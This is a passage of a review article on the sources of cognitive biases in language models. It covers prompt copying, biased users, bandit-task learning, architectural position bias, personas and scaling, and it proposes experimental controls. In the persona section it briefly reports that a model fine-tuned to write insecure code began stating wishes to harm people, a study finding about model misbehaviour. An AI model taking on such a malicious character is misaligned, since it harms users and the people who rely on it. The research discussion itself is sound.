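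Even if the models had copied the abstracts without being told to, this would not show where their ordinary biases come from. An abstract in the prompt comes directly before the question, whereas the same abstract in the pretraining data is a tiny share of the text and affects answers only through small changes to the weights. The sessions without an abstract are more informative about pretraining, and they suggest that the models did not learn loss aversion from papers about it. Psychologists have written about loss aversion since the 1970s, so both models had almost certainly trained on many such papers. Yet without an abstract, GPT-4o showed very little loss aversion and Qwen leaned toward gain seeking. Post-training may have removed a bias learned from those papers, but testing that would require the base models.

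The copying also depended on whether GPT-4o gave its decisions on the tosses one at a time or all together. When it gave them together, the reported behaviour affected only its decision on the toss with equal stakes, where accepting and refusing have the same expected payoff.

### A biased user and a neutral one

In conversation, a prompt is more likely to contain a user's bad reasoning than a summary of an experiment. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether models pick up the bias in such reasoning. They took scenarios for nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues and had a language model write user messages expressing each of the same nine biases. This gave 81 combinations of a bias in the user's message and a bias in the test, with 300 messages for each.

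A biased message changes two things at once, because it turns a single question into a conversation and also adds biased content. The researchers therefore tested each model with no earlier message, with a neutral one and with a biased one. If m is the bias score in each condition, then

|m_biased| − |m_none| = (|m_neutral| − |m_none|) + (|m_biased| − |m_neutral|)

The first bracket is the effect of having any earlier message, which the paper calls the presence effect. The second is the effect of the biased content.

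| Model | Score with no message | Presence effect | Content effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
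| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

The neutral message raised Llama 3.1 8B's score more than the biased one did. Without the neutral condition, the model's total would suggest that biased users make it more biased. The content effect was negative and statistically significant in five of the eight models. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models have been trained to resist obvious bias in a user's message, but they did not test this explanation.

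If models picked up the particular bias a user showed, a user who showed loss aversion should have increased the model's loss aversion more than its other biases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average content effect was −0.020 when the two biases matched and −0.026 when they did not, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.79). The other models also showed no advantage for matching biases on average. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things will take, may be an exception. In at least seven models, users who underestimated a task increased this bias more than the researchers estimated from the other eight kinds of user. However, the matching case would rank first among the nine by chance one time in nine, and all the models read the same messages, so their results are not independent.

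The presence effect is harder to interpret. Weerasekara and colleagues averaged absolute scores, which rise when answers become either more biased or more erratic. In the conversational conditions, as they describe them, the model also writes a reply before it reaches the question, so its own words may affect its decision. The main text defines the score by comparing a control answer with a treatment answer, but the appendix defines it by grading each choice against a key. The evidence for the small differences in the table is therefore weaker than their p-values suggest.

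These results are compatible with the finding that models copy reported behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih told their models what most people had chosen in the decision the models were about to make, whereas a user who reasons badly about a scenario gives the model no such answer to copy. Together, the two studies suggest that these models copy reported choices more readily than ways of reasoning.

### Learning badly from feedback

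A prompt can also contain the results of a model's own earlier choices. Psychologists study how people learn from such results with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. A language model can learn which machine pays best only from the record of past choices and payoffs in its prompt.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave five such tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. One task had four pairs of machines, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose within each pair 15 times and saw what both machines paid. It then chose between machines from different pairs, without further feedback.

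People in such tasks tend to remember whether a machine was the better one in its pair and partly forget how much it paid. They may then choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine because the $18 machine was the winner in its pair. There are 16 ways to match a winner with a loser from the same or another pair, and the winner pays more in 10 of them. An ideal player would therefore choose the winner 62.5% of the time. The four models chose it 72.1% of the time on average. When the prompt also stated which machine had paid more in each round, the figure rose to 92.6%.

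Across all five tasks, these added comparisons improved accuracy within the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show a similar trade-off. To describe it, Hayes and colleagues fitted a formula in which the value of a payoff is

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Both values run from 0 to 1. The absolute value places the payoff within the range of everything seen so far. With two machines, the relative value is 1 for the winner of the round and 0 for the loser. With payoffs between about $12 and $39, an $18 payoff has an absolute value of 0.22 and a $21 payoff has 0.33. Any ω above 0.1 makes the $18 winner look better than the $21 loser. The average estimate of ω was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons.

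The researchers also tried Gemma 7B, a base model, on the task with four pairs. It chose the former winners 61% of the time with the plain prompt and 91% with the comparisons. They conclude that the bias can arise from pretraining alone. But 61% is slightly below the ideal player's 62.5%, so the base model showed the bias only with the comparisons, which emphasise who had won. This looks like sensitivity to the emphasis of the text, because a human-like way of remembering rewards should also have produced the bias with the plain prompt.

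**The same averages from a different process**

Language models can closely match people's average choices while learning in a different way. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people make 100 choices between two options, showing them both payoffs after every round. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. People still chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight, and the models chose it 74 to 90% of the time.

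The order of the choices distinguishes the two. Right after a loss of 10 points, the models mostly avoided B, but they returned to it by the second round. The loss deterred people least three rounds later, and then they became more wary again. People also tended to switch after any surprise. If they had chosen A and saw B lose 10 points, they chose B next 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1. None of the models showed this reaction.

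On average across four tasks, the models chose whichever option had paid more in the last round 78 to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. In the task with the rare loss, a player who always followed this rule would choose B 90% of the time, since B wins nine rounds in ten. The rule therefore produces what looks like neglect of rare events without any judgement about how likely they are. Matching the human average is weak evidence of imitation here, and the models' failure to match people's reactions from round to round is evidence against imitation.

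The models relied on the last round even though every prompt listed the full history, so they could have calculated each option's average. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that next-token training leads models to favour recent text, because the last few sentences of a document are usually the most useful for predicting what comes next. The bias would then be a form of incomplete learning, in which models apply a habit that helps them predict text to a task where it doesn't help. Horowitz and Plonsky tested no base models, so post-training could also have contributed.

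**Greedy agents**

In those experiments, players saw the rewards for both options. When players see only the reward for the option they chose, they also have to explore. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models 50 rounds to find the best of ten buttons. Even with written reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 6.5 buttons on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. The models settled early on the best button they had found and never learned the rewards for the ones they hadn't tried.

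The smaller model also tended to repeat whatever its record contained most often. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, regardless of its reward. The 2B model chose that button 96% of the time and the 27B model 14%. The researchers attribute this repetition to pretraining, which rewards continuing a pattern. Their example prompt may also have encouraged it, because it ends by asking what the model predicts next. If a log shows someone pressing the blue button 50 times, the best prediction is that they will press it again, even if that is a poor choice.

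The larger model's problem was not ignorance of the method. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average payoff plus a bonus for having been tried rarely:

score = average payoff + c√(ln t/n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed the button, and c sets the size of the bonus. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In human text, people who work out the best option usually choose it, so this behaviour is not obviously imitation.

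When the researchers made each model try every button once at the start, the 27B model did almost as well as the algorithm, so it could use information once it had it. Reinforcement learning on the task's rewards made the 2B model try more buttons. It also cut the share of repeated choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, though the bias remained strong in longer runs. The prompt triggered the repetition, but training had determined how strongly the model reacted to the prompt.

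### Position in the prompt

People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. Language models can show a similar pattern in long prompts, using facts at the beginning and end more reliably than facts in the middle. *Memoria* (2023) repeats the usual explanation for primacy in people, which is that they have more chances to rehearse the early items. In a language model, the pattern could arise from the architecture instead.

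Most language models are transformers, which update their representation of each token in a series of layers. In every layer, a process called attention mixes in information from other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it, so that the model can't use the text it is learning to predict.

Consider a prompt of three tokens in which each token pays equal attention to everything it can see. After one layer, the third token's representation is one-third each of the first, second and third tokens. In the next layer, it averages three representations that already contain mixtures. The first token's representation contains only the first token, the second's is half made of it, and the third's is one-third made of it. The first token's share is now

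⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/18, or 61%

The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified network, each added layer shifts more weight to the first token, until it has nearly all of it.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add the result of attention to each token's existing representation. Suppose each layer's output is an equal mix of the old representation and the result of attention.

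| Share of the third token's representation | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half carried forward | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row has the same U shape as the human memory curve, although the network is untrained and has no memory to rehearse. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) likewise derives primacy from the causal mask and recency from residual connections.

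*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) confirmed the pattern in full-sized networks by measuring how strongly a small change at each position affects the final output. Versions of GPT-2 and a 24-layer Qwen2 model had the U shape before training, when their weights were random. Qwen2 had nearly the same curve without its positional encoding, the component that marks each token's position. An untrained network has no human text to imitate, so this part of the pattern must come from the architecture. It is therefore an optimisation failure by the definitions used so far, even though it appears only in response to a prompt's layout.

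Chowdhury's curve describes the influence of each position, not accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that it predicts which facts a trained model will find. Training also affects which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up an item in a list. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. But a full U shape appeared only when the training data placed the answers at the beginning and the end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) also produced the pattern through training. Models that learned to recall a whole list did so almost perfectly, those that learned to recall its most recent items showed recency, and those that learned both tasks together were worst in the middle.

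Primacy can also arise without a causal mask. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found both primacy and recency in Mamba, an architecture without attention. It traced primacy to channels that retain early information, and disrupting those channels weakened the effect. The pattern also depends on the task. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model recognised words from 12-word lists perfectly at every position. A perfect score leaves no room for a position effect, so this result is weak evidence about longer or harder lists.

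If rehearsal causes human primacy, people given less time for each word should show less of it. Typing speed doesn't affect how a transformer processes a prompt, but the model's primacy should depend on its number of layers, as Wu and colleagues observed in their small networks. A U-shaped curve alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has copied human memory.

### Controls that separate these effects

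Prompt ablation means removing or replacing one element of a prompt and measuring how the answer changes. Replacement is usually better, because deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the text around it. The best substitute for a biased message is a neutral one with the same number of tokens, in the same place. Weerasekara and colleagues used a neutral message but don't report matching its length to the biased ones, so length could explain some of the effect they attribute to content. In a test of anchoring, the neutral passage should also contain no numbers, since any number might act as an anchor.

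Ablation could also settle how much of GPT-4o's loss aversion was obedience. Researchers could combine the abstract on loss aversion, or an unrelated one of equal length, with either the instruction to use only that text or no instruction. If λ is the weight on losses, the contribution of the instruction is

(λ_abstract − λ_unrelated, with instruction) − (λ_abstract − λ_unrelated, without instruction)

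If the second bracket is still well above zero, the model copies the abstract without being told to. If it is close to zero, the original result came mostly from the model doing what it was told.

Shuffling the options helps separate the effect of position from a preference for a particular option. Hayes and colleagues listed the slot machines in a random order in each round and estimated that being listed first multiplied a machine's odds of being chosen by about 3.2. Because the order was random, this effect could not create an apparent preference for former winners. With a fixed order, it could have looked like a preference for the machine that was always first. Shuffling balances the effect across many answers, but a user who asks once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

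Researchers can shuffle a history of past rounds too. In the task with the rare loss, each round was independent, so the order of past payoffs didn't help predict the next one. A model that uses averages should give the same answer after a shuffle, while one that follows the last winner should often change it. To test for repetition, researchers could replace the log with one line per button that gives the number of tries and the average payoff. Each button's name then appears only once, so any remaining preference for the most-used button can't come from its name being repeated.

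Asking a model the same question in separate conversations shows how much its answers vary when nothing carries over from earlier turns. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) used this method to study whether a model's own earlier answers affect its confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 either answered a question and elaborated on it over four more turns, or answered it five times in separate conversations. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the connected turns and by 0.4 points over the separate conversations. Each model was tested on only 15 questions, and almost all of the fall came from the five open-ended ones. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was least confident about, which may itself have encouraged doubt.

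The same control exposed a problem with another of the study's measures, the gap between confidence and accuracy. In Gemini's separate conversations, this gap fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second attempts. Harshavardhan calls this a natural improvement from seeing the question again, but a model in a fresh context has no record of the first attempt, so the fall must come from the scoring or some other difference between the runs. In GPT-5.2, the gap grew from 0.355 to 0.629 over the connected turns. Since the measure can move by 0.32 when the prompt has not changed, this rise of 0.27 is not good evidence that the conversation had an effect.

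## How the persona changes the bias

A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it can continue a physician's notes or a teenager's messages. The bias in an answer may therefore depend on which speaker the model is portraying. When GPT-4 showed a large framing effect in its advice about the lung operation, it was answering in the role of 500 different clinicians. The effect may reflect how GPT-4 portrays clinicians rather than how it would advise a patient if it had not been given a role.

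### Many speakers and one default

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in 2022 that a language model works like a simulator, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly described a chatbot's answers as role play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit both and extend the idea to post-training. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to produce many personas because predicting text requires it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference while David secretly wants the same job, the model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which becomes the default.

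Research on the internal activity of models gives this account some support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to a single direction in that activity and reports that certain prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

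Marks and colleagues also argue that training the Assistant to give a response makes it more like the sort of character who would give that response. For example, when researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began producing statements about wanting to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request does not suggest a malicious character.

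If this is right, post-training could bring out a human bias that none of the example responses contained. If the examples sound like a careful human adviser, the model might also produce other habits it associates with such advisers, including a preference for sure gains. This would be imitation, even though the bias would appear only after tuning. Marks and colleagues did not test cognitive biases, so this is only a possible explanation for the biases that Itzhak and colleagues found in tuned models but not in most of their base models.

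The account also suggests testing whether a bias changes with the described speaker. Marks and colleagues compare a model's mistake with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. An author who doesn't know it will give the wrong figure to every character, including the scientists. Similarly, a bias looks like a property of the model if it stays the same for every speaker, and like portrayal if it changes.

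The coin-toss bias that Nguyen studied seems to belong to the model. Marks and colleagues also found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When heads led to the harmless task, the model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model was typically close to even. The user's coin toss should not depend on which task the Assistant prefers, so post-training seems to have changed more than the answers the model gives as the Assistant.

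The preference for answering "no" may depend on the persona. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible traits of the Assistant: being knowledgeable, and answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. If so, the preference should weaken when the model answers as someone else, but they did not test this.

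### What else a persona instruction changes

Telling a model to answer as someone else also changes the wording and tone of the prompt, and sometimes the task. "Which would you choose?" may read as a request for advice, while the same question addressed to "a typical retail investor" may read as a request for a prediction.

A persona can also affect how well the model reasons. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that scores on reasoning tests were 33% lower on average when the model was given the persona of a physically disabled person rather than an able-bodied one. The questions had nothing to do with disability. The drop came from false assumptions about disabled people, so the model was portraying a stereotype.

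Lower accuracy can also shrink a bias score, as it may have done for belief bias in the base models. Suppose a model judges 90% of arguments correctly when believability points to the right answer and 70% when the argument is about invented things, for a score of +0.20. Now suppose a persona makes it guess on half of the questions. The two figures become

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

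The score falls to +0.10 because of the questions that the model guesses. It is as biased as before on every other question, so the lower score doesn't show that the new speaker is less biased.

A score that stays constant across personas is evidence against portrayal only when the people described are known to differ on the test. Schelb and colleagues gave several models a questionnaire that measures whether someone focuses more on achieving gains or on avoiding losses. The scores differed strongly between models but not significantly between personas. However, each persona consisted only of a title and a surname, such as "Ms." followed by a name common in one of five ethnic groups. If the real groups hardly differ, a model that portrays people accurately should give nearly the same answers for all of them.

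### Predicting individuals and matching groups

The largest test of persona descriptions used Psych-201, the collection of experiment transcripts on which post-training made models worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, containing questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. Where the data were available, the interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires.

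These details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted each person's responses. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 in the tuned Llama 3.2 3B to d = +0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B. It was similarly small in base and tuned models, and remained small in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

Other researchers have had more success with group averages. When Hoq and Weninger had GPT-5.2 answer as each of their participants, it came close to the human gap between ratings of friendly and hostile headlines. The two results are compatible, because a model can predict a group's average exactly and still predict its members poorly. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people choose a sure gain, and the two groups are the same size. A model that ignores age gives everyone a probability of 50%, for an average penalty of 0.69. A model that uses each group's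 true rate reproduces the 20-point gap exactly, but its penalty falls only to 0.67, because most of the uncertainty is about differences between people of the same age.

The interview could also add little in the Psych-201 test, because the model sees all of a participant's earlier responses before it predicts the next one, and 50 previous choices may be far more informative than a date of birth. A fairer test of the descriptions would cover only each person's first few responses.

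The near-zero effect shows that the details in the descriptions don't help to predict individuals, but it leaves open whether a persona changes a model's biases. A description could move many predictions, some toward the participant's response and some away from it, without changing the average penalty.

### Simulated participants in a conversation

If a model portrays biased people well, its biases should grow and shrink under the same conditions as theirs. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this by varying cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision. Some first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings depended on those of musicians mentioned earlier,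 and then remember the details. This second group reported much higher mental demand.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 and six other models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked for that person's decision. The mildest instruction told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. A second told it to answer naturally, as a human participant. The strongest told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and named framing, status quo bias and anchoring.

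The table shows the size of each bias after the easy and the demanding conversation. The measure is Cohen's h, which compares two percentages:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

A difference between 70% and 50% gives 0.41, and the largest possible value is about 3.14.

| Decision | People | GPT-4.1 as a participant | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan, lives saved or lost | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
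| Restaurant, distance or travel time | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.24 | 1.17 → 0.93 |
| Transport, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Road safety budget, status quo | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.50 → 0.89 | 2.78 → 2.78 |
| Investment, status quo | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |
| College job, status quo | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 | 2.19 → 2.63 |

With the mildest instruction, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of the 12 conditions on whether there was a significant bias. People showed a significant bias in 6 conditions, so a model that was always biased would have matched them in 6. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 was biased in 11 conditions, including both versions of the investment decision, where people showed no status quo bias. It was following the instruction rather than portraying the participants. Its effects were also often several times larger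 than people's, which may be partly because Pilli and Nallur set the temperature to zero.

The models did much worse at reproducing the effect of cognitive load. In people, the demanding conversation significantly strengthened two of the framing effects (rescue plan and transport) and had no significant effect on the other four biases. In the mildest role, GPT-4.1 reproduced the increase for the rescue plan but not for transport. It also became significantly less biased about the budget, although people did not. When told to be biased, it reproduced the increase for transport but not for the rescue plan.

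Pilli and Nallur's comparison across models gives little support to the claim in their summary that the models reproduced the interaction between load and bias. For each combination of seven models and three instructions, they correlated the model's changes in the six biases with people's changes. Twelve of the 21 correlations were negative, and none was significant at the 5% level. Six data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so the results don't rule out a modest match.

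A companion paper, Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), covers the three status quo decisions. It uses the same 1,100 participants and the same GPT-4.1 results as that half of the larger study, so it is not independent confirmation. The model's predictions depended little on the person. When the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text, the predictions' accuracy fell only slightly. They conclude that the model captured "what humans tend to do", but not what a particular human was likely to do. This fits the Psych-201 result.

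The models did not reproduce the effect of cognitive load, which suggests that they were not simulating the process behind human framing effects. This is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because text rarely records how tired or distracted its author was when making a choice.

### Investors and partisans

Pilli and Nallur asked their models to predict the behaviour of particular people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, instead gave models a general role and measured how it changed the models' own choices. They tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

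Telling the model, in one added sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs, though the increase for beliefs was only marginally significant. Telling it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share for preferences by 3.9 points and had no significant effect on beliefs.

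The two roles moved preferences in opposite directions, as expected if the models were portraying those roles, but the changes were small, so most of the models' bias did not depend on which of the two roles they were given. The comparison is also uneven, because the sentence about the rational investor specifies a norm as well as a role. Researchers could separate the two by asking a model to use expected utility without giving it a role, or by asking it to answer as an investor known for careful decisions without naming a method.

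Bini and colleagues suggest that the roles worked partly by changing how the models reasoned. In the role of rational investors, the models labelled their own reasoning analytical 11.4 percentage points more often, and answers with that label were more often rational. But the models chose the label as part of their answers, and a model portraying a rational investor would be likely to call its reasoning analytical whether or not it had reasoned differently.

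More detailed help worked no better than the short role. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles, and told the models to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Despite the instruction, the models may also have copied the behaviour the summary described, as models did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments.

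**Motivated reasoning**

Some biases make sense only for particular speakers. In motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion they want instead of the one the evidence supports. For example, Americans in one experiment agreed more with their own party's position on an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. A model without a persona has no party affiliation, so this bias would not make sense for it.

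Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated that experiment and three others with ten models. They call these "base" models because the prompts assigned no persona, but the models had been through post-training. Changes in the models' opinions across conditions did not closely follow the changes in people's. The highest rank correlation in any experiment was 0.53, and several were close to zero or negative. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four experiments.

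Dash and colleagues (2025) found motivated reasoning in models after assigning them personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender. If the bias appears only when the prompt gives the speaker a political identity, the model is probably portraying someone with that identity.

However, when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic profiles, the answers still did not follow the human pattern. They did this only for an experiment on fracking and nanotechnology, which used politicised claims about science to try to bias people. A better test would assign a party to the model in the experiment on the energy law, where the human effect depended on party loyalty. The model would be portraying a partisan if it changed sides when it was assigned a different party, and showing its own preference if it kept favouring the same side.

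### Three questions about the same problem

Researchers can separate the speaker from the model by asking for three answers to the same problem: what the model itself would choose, what most people would choose, and what the correct answer is. One suitable problem, which Bini and colleagues took from Kahneman and Tversky, has two versions:

- Someone has just received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more.
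- Someone has just received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Both versions offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Expected utility theory allows either option but requires the same choice both times. To get the correct answer, a researcher should therefore ask the model what someone who cares only about the final amount should do, and the model's answer should not change between versions.

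The bias score for each of the three questions is the difference between the answers to its two versions. The table shows what the main patterns would suggest.

| Own choice | Most people | Correct answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Unbiased | The model can apply the norm, but its own choices follow the human pattern. It may have imitated people, or a reward may have favoured the same bias. |
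| Unbiased | Biased | Unbiased | The model has learned about the human bias and shows it only when portraying people. |
| Biased | Unbiased | Unbiased | The bias belongs to the default persona and does not match what the model predicts of people. A faulty reward is a likely cause. |
| Biased | Biased | Biased | The bias affects every speaker, which suggests incomplete learning or an effect of the prompt's layout. |
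| Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased | The model shows no bias on this problem and does not predict one in people. |

Interpreting these scores also requires human answers to the same problems. Suppose people score +0.20, while the model scores +0.60 both when it chooses for itself and when it predicts what most people would choose. Its prediction is 0.40 too high and matches its own score, so it may be using its own tendency as a guide to other people's. If the model predicted +0.20 but scored +0.60 itself, that would suggest that it represents the human bias accurately and has a larger bias of its own.

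If all three answers are biased and relabelling the options changes the model's prediction of what most people would choose, that prediction reflects a tendency of the model.

Researchers should ask the three questions in separate conversations and change as few words as possible between them. They should also use new problems, try several wordings and sample many answers.

Pilli and Nallur's results allow part of this comparison. When GPT-4.1 saw only the investment problem, its choice matched the participants' choices 28% of the time. When it also had a role and the person's demographic details, it matched them 62% of the time. There were only two options, so at 28% the model usually chose the one the participants did not. Its own choice therefore clearly differed from its prediction of people's choices. But these figures measure which investment the model chose, not whether calling one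 of them the status quo changed the choice, and nobody asked the model for the correct answer.

Base models need a different version of the test because they have no default speaker whose answer would count as the model's own. Researchers could place the same problem in three kinds of document: a survey form that a participant is filling in, a report of what most participants chose, and a textbook's answer key. If a base model shows the bias in the form and the report but not in the answer key, it has learned which speakers are biased. Comparing its answers in each document with the tuned model's own answers would show which of those speakers the Assistant resembles most.

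## Whether a bias changes as models grow or reason longer

If language models copy a bias from human text, models that predict the text better should have bias scores closer to the level in that text. If the bias comes from incomplete learning, more capable models should show less of it, and extra time to reason may reduce it too. Researchers have therefore compared bias across model sizes and lengths of reasoning.

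Both predictions can fail. Incomplete learning can make a bias grow before it shrinks, because a model has to understand a question before it can fall for the trap in it. Suppose a model understands a question with probability u and, having understood it, avoids the trap with probability a. It then gives the tempting wrong answer at a rate of

u(1 − a)

In an invented example, a small model with u = 0.1 and a = 0 falls for the trap 10% of the time, a medium one with u = 0.8 and a = 0.1 does so 72% of the time, and a large one with u = 1 and a = 0.9 does so 10% of the time. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would see the bias grow with ability, as expected from imitation, although none of the models had copied anyone.

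An imitated bias can also shrink when a model reasons in writing. People who write out their working probably make fewer mistakes than people who answer at once, so a model that imitates them faithfully should improve too. Comparisons between generations of models are even harder to interpret, because developers change the size, the training text and the post-training at the same time.

### Intuitive errors in OpenAI's early models

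Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people on 200 trick questions. Three quarters of the questions were new versions of the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting.

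| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Models smaller than curie gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they didn't understand the question. Davinci-003 gave it more often than people did. This is still consistent with imitation, because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates any tendency most people share.

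Size probably does not explain ChatGPT's sudden improvement, since OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003. Written reasoning explains only part of it. Nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers included some working, but its accuracy hardly changed when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. When they told davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only to 28%. Other mistakes made up the rest of the change, so reasoning reduced the model's human-like errors much more than it improved its accuracy.

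The remaining explanation is post-training, which may have included similar puzzles. With 30 solved examples in the prompt, davinci-003's accuracy on bat-and-ball problems rose from 0% to 78%. Practice is less likely to explain the results on the other 50 questions, each of which contained a different false premise. Davinci-003 answered as if the premise were true 72% of the time, even though it had learned the relevant fact, compared with 64% for people. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of these questions correctly.

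The earlier rise is also hard to attribute to imitation alone, because OpenAI had been training on human feedback since davinci-002. An earlier version of the work, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), found the same errors in two open models, BLOOM (56%) and LLaMA (63%), so the errors were not peculiar to OpenAI's training. It also found that davinci-003 answered 98% of the doubling puzzles correctly once the phrase about doubling was removed. The phrase that misleads people had misled the model too, as we would expect from imitation. But a model that had merely learned to divide by two whenever it saw "half" would behave the same way, because dividing by two is the right method once the phrase is removed.

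### Unwanted imitation and its reversal

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) sort the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions, by probable cause. One cause is "unwanted imitation", in which a better predictor reproduces more of the mistakes in its training text. They put only one of the winning tasks in this category, though they also include the superstitions in TruthfulQA.

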